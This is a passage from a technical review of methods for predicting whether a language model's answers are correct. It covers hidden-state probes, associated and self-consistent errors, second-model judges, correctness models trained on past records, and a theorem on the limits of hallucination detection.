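The control does not adjust for topic, wording or difficulty, and difficulty alone could predict success well. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard. Suppose there were equal numbers of each, with pass rates of 80%, 30% and 10%. These rates are invented, but they average out to the 40% that Di Cicco observed. A predictor that used only the difficulty label would then have an AUROC of 0.82.

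The wording of the task may also be enough for a fairly good prediction. Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench too, to predict whether at least one of five programs would pass. For two small coding models, classifiers using hidden states had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, while classifiers using only the prompt's words had 0.86 and 0.84. Di Cicco didn't test a classifier of the second kind, so it is unclear how much of the 0.881 requires access to the model.

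When a program failed, Di Cicco showed the model the error message and let it try again, up to four times. The model fixed only 20 of the 266 failed programs. Since retrying rarely helps, a predicted failure is a reason to send the task elsewhere, at least for this model.

### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model can write thousands of words between the question and the answer, and it may make or correct a mistake anywhere along the way. The hidden state at the end of the question comes before all of this. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured what happens to their linear probe as GPT-OSS-20B reasons at greater length. The AUROC for predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right was:

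| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC, school competition problems | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The headline average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but it gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 5,000 from MATH. At high effort the model got only two AIME questions wrong, so the AIME figure of 0.375 is close to meaningless. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77. There is no decline on MATH. The decline on AMC is more convincing than the one on AIME because it involves thousands of questions.

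Where predictions do get worse, it is plausibly because the model settles on its answer during the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether hidden states before the reasoning could predict which answer a model would give, whether right or wrong. On questions about anachronisms and social situations, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for all five models. On logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most, it was between 0.688 and 0.878. If the final answer is not yet settled when the reasoning begins, whether it will be correct must be partly undetermined at that point.

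A model's hidden states contain some information about whether it will succeed before it starts to answer. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of mathematics problems, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Before Llama 3.1 8B had written a word, a classifier using its hidden states predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. BERT, a small language model given only the text of the question, reached 53.5% to 69.1%. Waiting for the complete solution raised the hidden-state classifier's accuracy from 60% to 69.4% on algebra problems but made no real difference on olympiad problems.

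Reading only the beginning of the reasoning is a possible compromise, since a system can still stop before generating the rest. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the hidden state after the first step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the score for the full reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first step gave only 0.686. These figures don't show how much the first step improves on a prediction from the question alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured that more directly by adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to a baseline that already included the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09.

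One can also ask a model in advance whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 Python tasks. They had to turn reasoning off, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then judge a finished answer. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

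They then offered models a series of tasks that earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks. Overconfidence persists in newer models on longer work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on tasks that involve operating a computer through text commands. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the worst, Qwen3.5 9B, by 38 to 41. A router that used those estimates without correcting them would keep too many tasks on the weaker model.

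### The limit of a question-only score

A predictor that sees only the question gives every answer the same score, so even a perfect one makes mistakes when the model's answers vary. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) makes the general point that the model's randomness would leave even a perfect assessor with some error.

The size of this limit depends on how the success rates are spread. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, and a predictor knows exactly which are which. Of the right answers, 64% come from the easier half (0.9 / 1.4), and of the wrong answers, 83% come from the harder half (0.5 / 0.6). A random right answer therefore has the higher score 54% of the time and ties with the wrong one 40% of the time:

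AUROC = 0.54 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.74

A predictor that uses only the question cannot score above 0.74 on these answers, however good its probe or training data. That limit would be 0.5 if the model had an 80% success rate on every question, and 1 if it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest.

This limit doesn't apply to many published scores because of how researchers define success. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues always took the most likely token, so each question had one fixed answer, and randomness can't explain their poor results on GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. Their score of 0.864 therefore measures how well P(IK) ranks questions, and the same predictor would generally score lower if it had to rank individual sampled answers.

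## Why some wrong answers look like right ones to the model

A language model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago instead of Honolulu. Obama's name appears near Chicago in a great deal of text, and a model that has learned this link can give "Chicago" a high probability. Asked where an obscure person was born, the same model might answer Portland without having learned any link between that person and the city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these two errors arise differently inside the model, and that detectors reliably catch only the second kind.

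The link between Obama and Chicago can produce true sentences too. The paper's example is that Obama studied in Chicago, which happens to be false. He went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. With "taught" in place of "studied" the example works. One learned association then leads to a right answer about Obama's job and a wrong one about his birthplace, and the computation behind both may be nearly the same. (The slip also shows how easily an association passes for a fact.)

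### Sorting errors by what they depend on

Cheang and colleagues gave two open models, LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 sentences to complete. Each asked for somebody's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of X is". The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name:

1. Run the model normally and record the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.
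2. Run it again with attention from the name blocked. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token position to another, so the position that produces the answer now receives little or nothing about who the person is.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if nothing changed.
4. Compare the result with the average movement for right answers. A wrong answer that moved more than this average is an associated error, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated error.

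LLaMA completed 3,506 sentences correctly. Of its 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated, or 16%. Mistral's share was 14%.

The cut-off is rather arbitrary, and so is the 16% figure. Because the cut-off is an average, many right answers must fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors depend on the name about as much as an ordinary right answer does. The labels identify the most strongly associated errors.

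The share of errors that are associated also depends on how famous the subject is. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 34% and 14%, so 29% of the errors about them were associated. People presumably ask chatbots about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, which would make associated errors more common in practice than in the full test.

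### How well detectors separate them

For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simple scores that need no access to hidden states. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
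| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Fame of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's results were similar, with the hidden state at the last token scoring 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Agreement among five sampled answers did no better than the probes, scoring 0.62 for LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 for its unassociated ones.

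The way the errors were sorted probably explains part of the result for token probability. Blocking the name has its largest effect when the model had concentrated its probability on a few answers, so the sorting tends to put confident errors in the associated group. The trained probes are better evidence. They could use any difference between associated errors and right answers, and the best one still put nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

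When a model has little information about a person, its hidden state at the last token mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, so unassociated errors look alike. In LLaMA's late layers, the hidden states for these errors had an average similarity to each other of about 0.5, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The average was about 0.2 for right answers and associated errors, because each of those hidden states carries information about a particular person. This may be why a probe can learn to detect unassociated errors but has more trouble with associated ones, which have no comparable pattern in common. It also fits the suspicion that the trivia probes described in the previous section mostly measured familiarity.

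Cheang and colleagues also tried training LLaMA to refuse to answer. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. It refused 82% of new unassociated errors, but also 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had originally got right, so it didn't separate associated errors from right answers. A version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new associated errors.

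This experiment is close to the fair test of "harder" proposed earlier, but it doesn't sort errors by whether the training text supports them. Text that links Obama with Chicago doesn't say he was born there, so an associated error can still be a hallucination under the definition in *HalluLens*. But if "hallucination" means an answer invented without even such an association, the experiment does support the claim that wrong answers in general are harder to catch. Token probability needs no training, so its AUROC over all of LLaMA's errors is roughly the weighted average of the two groups, about 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the unassociated errors alone. With the mix of errors that LLaMA made about the most famous people, it would be about 0.75. Both averages are lower because they include the associated errors, on which token probability does no better than chance.

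### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) classify errors by the model's behaviour, without explaining what causes them. They take the model's most likely answer to a question, then sample 15 more with some randomness. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. In the warfarin case, a model that names nitrofurantoin all 16 times has made a self-consistent error.

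Getting the same answer in 15 samples doesn't prove that a model would never answer differently. An answer with a 95% chance on each draw has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples (0.95¹⁵), so the label also covers errors the model makes very often but not always.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent errors and self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, on a set of science questions called SciQ. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell steeply, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are self-consistent.

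They then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SciQ and TriviaQA. Averaged over the eight combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
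| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero. A right answer can at best tie with it, and any right answer whose wording varies enough to change its meaning looks more doubtful than the error. So the AUROC should be 0.5 at most. Two of the eight results were slightly higher, at 0.52 and 0.54, perhaps because the entropy came from different samples. The result is still useful because it shows how a popular method performs on a group of errors that doesn't shrink as models get larger.

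The probes' respectable AUROC of 0.81 is more surprising, because it shows that a model's hidden states can contain some sign of an error that never appears in its answers. But the probes scored 10 to 14 points lower on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, and dropped further when they had been trained on a different subject.

Self-consistent errors and associated errors probably overlap, but they aren't identical. Sampling gave an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors, which is poor but better than chance, so at least some of those answers must vary between samples. Nobody seems to have classified the same set of errors by both criteria.

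### What a second model's hidden states add

The rows marked "with a second model" use what Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to another model, which reads them without writing anything. A second probe, trained on that model's hidden states, produces its own error score, and a weighted average combines the two:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

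The weight λ is whichever value works best on a separate set of questions. If λ is 0.5 and the probes assign error scores of 0.2 and 0.8 to the nitrofurantoin answer, the combined score is 0.5.

Some of the gain comes from probing a stronger model. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe reached 0.825, while a probe on the much larger Qwen2.5 72B reached 0.869. The best λ was 1, which ignores the original model. But a smaller model can also help. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.813 on its own but raised the combined score to 0.845, so the two probes must have missed different errors.

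Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from one pair of models, and the Llama model is five times the size of the Qwen model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

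The 9.6% and the 87% are compatible because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues start from one model's errors and include cases where the other model was right. The legal study looks only at models that were wrong, and a multiple-choice question gives them few wrong options. A second model helps when it is right where the first is wrong, but if both are wrong, they may well give the same answer.

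Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make this precise for two models that judge whether the same claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Using one type of probe, they found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. The measured rate of shared errors with that probe was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from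 different families. With another type of probe, the rate was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as its family.

Using probes to read the models' hidden states didn't make the errors more independent either. The probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than the models' written verdicts.

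Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so two models that accept both claims have made a mistake. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and this check misses the error. In the written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but only 11% could be shown to be false from contradictions alone. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

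### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. To test for this, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first asked each question six times, once without random sampling and five times with it. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference answer. Then they changed the text around the question.

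Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 24% of these known questions wrong after the prompt changed. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions, but the models still got 4% to 12% wrong when instructed to be truthful. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt called for answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate". The original prompts contained three worked examples and the truthful ones contained only one, so the instruction may not have caused the errors.

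In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the models really had the knowledge. They shifted the models' hidden states in a direction calculated from right and wrong answers, without supplying any facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions classed as known, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the models had got wrong in all six attempts.

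*HACK* also measures how confident the models were in their errors on known questions, using the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it uses the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Under ordinary prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the confident side of the cut-off. Such prompts caused errors on about 4% to 11% of the known questions, so confident errors, which a cut-off would miss, affected very roughly 0.3% to 5% of those questions.

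A stricter confidence cut-off would catch more confident errors, but it would also withhold more right answers, many of which have low confidence. These errors are also not just random noise. When the researchers compared different prompts on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the sets of confident errors overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

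*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its errors. On questions whose answers it knew, Mistral 7B gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5, while the instruction-tuned version gave about a fifth of its wrong answers at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

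In *HACK*, confidence-based methods detected errors well in general but did poorly on confident errors, while a probe on the model's hidden states did almost equally well on both. Training the probe with extra examples of confident errors improved it further. But Kim and colleagues found that hidden-state signals were worse at catching semantic illusions, which rewording can correct, than confabulations, which it can't.

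Asking the same question in different ways might expose some of these errors. Repeating the prompt word for word samples only from the wording that misled the model, whereas the polar bear might reappear under another wording. The overlap between prompts suggests that rewording wouldn't catch every error.

### Newer models and reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024, and none reasoned at length before answering. The 2026 experiments mostly measure whether newer models still repeat their errors, and show that they do.

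*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, there were many cases (77%) in which GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Of those highly consistent answers, 48% were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate, so its agreement was a better guide to correctness. When GPT-4.1 mini worked step by step, the proportion of its consistent answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

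The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A user could easily detect this preference by changing the order of the options between samples. An exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence. The two smaller Claude models also shared wrong answers with GPT models more often than expected by chance.

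It is hard to learn what reasoning does by comparing different models, because they differ in so many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this by using Qwen3, which can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. He drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem agree:

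C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose five of eight answers to the warfarin question are wrong. If four of them name nitrofurantoin and one names cephalexin, then C is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. C rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so C might have risen only because the problems it still gets wrong are ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems that produced at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. C still rose in all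 nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. That leaves far fewer errors to catch, but disagreement between samples is a weaker sign of those that remain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher token probability were also more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. A predictor fitted in one mode could therefore rank wrong answers above right ones in the other.

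There are similar signs in medicine, where *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts, which is broader than repeating one answer. More consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on ordinary tests. Stated confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones either. In one DeepSeek setting in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the model's average confidence was nearly the same for both. In that setting, when the model correctly answered a question comparing two candidates, it also got both supporting questions right only 62% of the time, so shortcuts may have produced some of its other correct answers.

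Hidden states are still the best evidence of such errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found signals of error during reasoning in models from several families and sizes, even where the written text showed no sign of a mistake. Four attempts to correct the reasoning with those signals failed, but prediction only requires reading them. It is not yet known whether associated errors are as hard to detect in reasoning models. Cheang and colleagues didn't test any, and outsiders can't run the attention-blocking test on closed models.

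### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

A mathematical result limits detection in general. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, which they call a language. The detector doesn't know which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it must output a verdict on whether the model ever produces falsehoods. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

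Such a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some method can identify the real world from the same true statements. The proof constructs each one from the other.

Suppose a method can identify which possible world is the actual one. A detector can then go through all possible statements in order and check whether the language model produces any that are false in that world. If the model does, the detector will eventually find one.

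If a detector exists, we can use it to identify the real world by treating each candidate's set of statements as a language model's output and running the detector on it. We rule out a candidate that lacks a true statement when that statement appears. A candidate that contains every true statement and some false ones never conflicts with the statements shown, but the detector eventually reports that it contains falsehoods. The first candidate on the list that passes both checks is eventually the real world.

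Identification from true statements is impossible for most lists of worlds, so detection is too. The paper's illustration of this is wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. The paper claims that no detector exists for a list with one world for each whole number i, where the "true statements" are the multiples of i. But the smallest multiple of i is i itself, so once i has appeared, the smallest number seen so far identifies the world.

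Detection is impossible for the following list of possible worlds. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on, and in one further world every statement is true. The language model can produce all of the statements. Suppose we show the detector statement 1 repeatedly. This might be world 1, where the model produces falsehoods, so the detector must eventually report that it does. We then show statement 2 until the detector reports this again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of the world in which every statement is true and the model is never wrong. Yet the detector has reported falsehoods infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct verdict.

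The difficulty disappears if the detector eventually sees every statement labelled as true or false, because it then only has to check whether the language model would produce any of those labelled false. In world 5, statement 6 will eventually arrive labelled "false", and the detector's verdict won't change after that. This method works for every list of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled, as the probes in this section are.

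The setting is highly idealised. There are no prompts, the examples contain no mistakes, every statement is either true or false, and computation is unlimited. The detector judges the model as a whole, not individual answers, and it may take any amount of time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that most of these simplifications make detection easier, so the real problem should be harder. That doesn't quite follow, because the theorem requires a detector that is eventually never wrong, for any order of examples. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that ranks 90% of pairs correctly on the questions a hospital asks.

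The positive result is also limited, because the detector catches a falsehood only after someone has labelled that exact statement. A correctness predictor has to generalise from labelled errors to answers nobody has checked, and the theorem doesn't establish when this is possible. It also doesn't show that predicting correctness is harder than detecting hallucinations. Its definition of hallucination covers every statement outside the true set, so its limits apply equally to both tasks.

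## Using another model to judge the answer

The cross-model probe requires access to a second model's hidden states. A simpler method, which works through any chat window, is to show the second model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. How much this helps depends on what the second model knows and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Judges, verifiers and correctness models

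Researchers build such assessors in three ways, which differ mainly in the training data:

- An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with instructions to assess an answer. It usually has no extra training for the job, so it relies on what it already knows. P(True) is the special case in which the judge also wrote the answer.
- A verifier, or reward model, is a model that developers have trained to score answers. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Others learn from whole answers, or single steps of reasoning, with labels for right and wrong.
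- A correctness model learns from records of past answers. Each record holds a question, a model's response, usually the model's name, and whether the response was right.

A judge would compare the warfarin answer with the information it has about antibiotics. A reward model trained on preferences might score the answer highly just because the explanation is clear. A correctness model could also take into account that the model that wrote the answer often gets drug interactions wrong. A reward model can't do that because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, its training data doesn't include which model wrote each answer.

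### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

Asking a model to judge its own answer makes most sense if it has special insight into when it is right. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and another model marked the responses using the answer key. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own correctness and, separately, the other model's. They used about 10,000 marked responses for training and about 3,500 others for testing. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the response.

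| Answers by | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.776 | 0.747 | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.844 | 0.875 |

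Xiao and colleagues emphasise the accuracies achieved from the question alone, such as 77.6% and 78.2% for predicting Llama's success. These are weak evidence of predictive skill. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right and Qwen 83.5%, so a predictor that called every answer right would have done about as well as any of the four.

The AUROCs are more informative. Given only the question, Qwen was somewhat better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answers would be correct. This could be a faint sign of self-knowledge, but Llama had no such advantage in predicting its own success. With the response visible, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers, which seems correct.

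Training might have obscured any self-knowledge the models had, so five smaller models also judged their own and one another's answers without training. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of each model's answers, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.84, though it judged its own answers least well. Of the five, Mistral 7B was the worst at judging Mistral's answers. In a separate test with training, Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma 3 27B judged the same answers with 83.1% accuracy.

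### Learning from eight models' records

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the MMLU records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared this general correctness model with P(True) and with Qwen3 8B predictors each trained on a single model's records.

| Answers by | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, one model's records | AUROC, eight models' records | ECE, P(True) | ECE, one model's records | ECE, eight models' records |
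|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.219 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.197 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The general model matched or beat predictors trained specifically on Phi-3-mini or Qwen3 32B, even though its training data contained no answers from either. Across the eight models in its training data, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than the single-model predictors'. Calibration was nearly the same for both, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from training on any records at all. The general model was also trained on eight times as many records as each single-model predictor, which may explain some of its advantage.

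Whether the general model uses each model's history is less clear. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answering model's name from a version given only the question and the chosen letter, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of a single-model predictor. On MMLU, the general model therefore seems mostly to judge whether the answer is right, much as a verifier would. Xiao and colleagues accept that the general model's own knowledge may account for much of its success on MMLU, and that this could change on questions where that knowledge is limited.

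When at most 5% of the released Llama 3 70B answers could be wrong, the general model allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a single-model predictor. Llama's own confidence was a weak baseline, since its P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.584, so the 10.8% gain is a better guide to what the other models' records add.

The general model transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, it had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Their AUROCs were nearly identical (0.896 and 0.895), so only the general model's calibration was worse. Xiao and colleagues corrected this by remapping the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA records, roughly 700 answers. The ECE fell to 0.031, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist largely of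 general knowledge questions, so this was a fairly small shift.

A team that can't train a model can put past results in the prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B five similar questions with Gemma 3 27B's graded answers, and the AUROC for judging Gemma's next answer rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The same method didn't help the smaller Qwen3 8B.

### The dispute over self-knowledge

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of whether their own answers are correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. Their linear probe had an advantage on unfamiliar subjects, and they take this as evidence that the model contains a signal that isn't in the question's text.

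Both results can be true because the experiments used different baselines and different test questions. The baseline in Xiao and colleagues' test was another large language model, which has its own hidden states and its own information about which subjects are obscure. The probe's baseline was a simple text classifier. Beating that classifier shows that a language model's hidden states are useful, but not that they have to come from the model that will answer.

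Xiao and colleagues ran their cross-prediction test within MMLU, while the probe's advantage appeared only on subjects it hadn't been trained on.

A direct test would train one probe on the answering model's hidden states and another on a different model's, then compare them on new subjects. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, with the other model reading the same question, but did not compare them on new subjects. On ordinary test sets, the answering model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage.

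Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage to using a model's own hidden states rather than another model's. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a signal that Gemma will succeed tends to predict that Llama will too. They therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did for factual questions, but still not for mathematics.

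The advantage is small. In a version that included a larger model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA, and the published figures imply that the better probes still scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. The selection of questions also puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed is also a sign that the answering model will fail. The result is decent evidence that a model's hidden states contain information specific to that model about the facts it has learned. It gives little reason to expect better predictions on an ordinary mix of questions, and it does not show whether the advantage would be larger on new subjects.

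For someone choosing a model to predict whether an answer is correct, the model's accuracy on the subject matters more than whether it wrote the answer. A hospital would probably get better predictions from the available model that is most accurate on questions about drugs than from the model that wrote the answer.

### Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong. A system releases an answer only when the two agree. The share of questions that both get wrong follows from the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors:

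0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.3) | Fully shared (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 837 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 37 | 100 |
| They disagree | 180 | 126 | 0 |
| Wrong among released answers | 1.2% | 4.2% | 10% |
| First model's errors caught | 90% | 63% | 0% |

With independent errors, the second model catches 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes but also withholds 90 right answers. With fully shared errors, the models never disagree, so the second model catches no mistakes. The models' accuracy is the same in all three columns, so knowing that a judge is 90% accurate isn't enough to tell how many mistakes it will catch.

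Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues used probes on pairs of models to judge the same false claims, and disagreement between the two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

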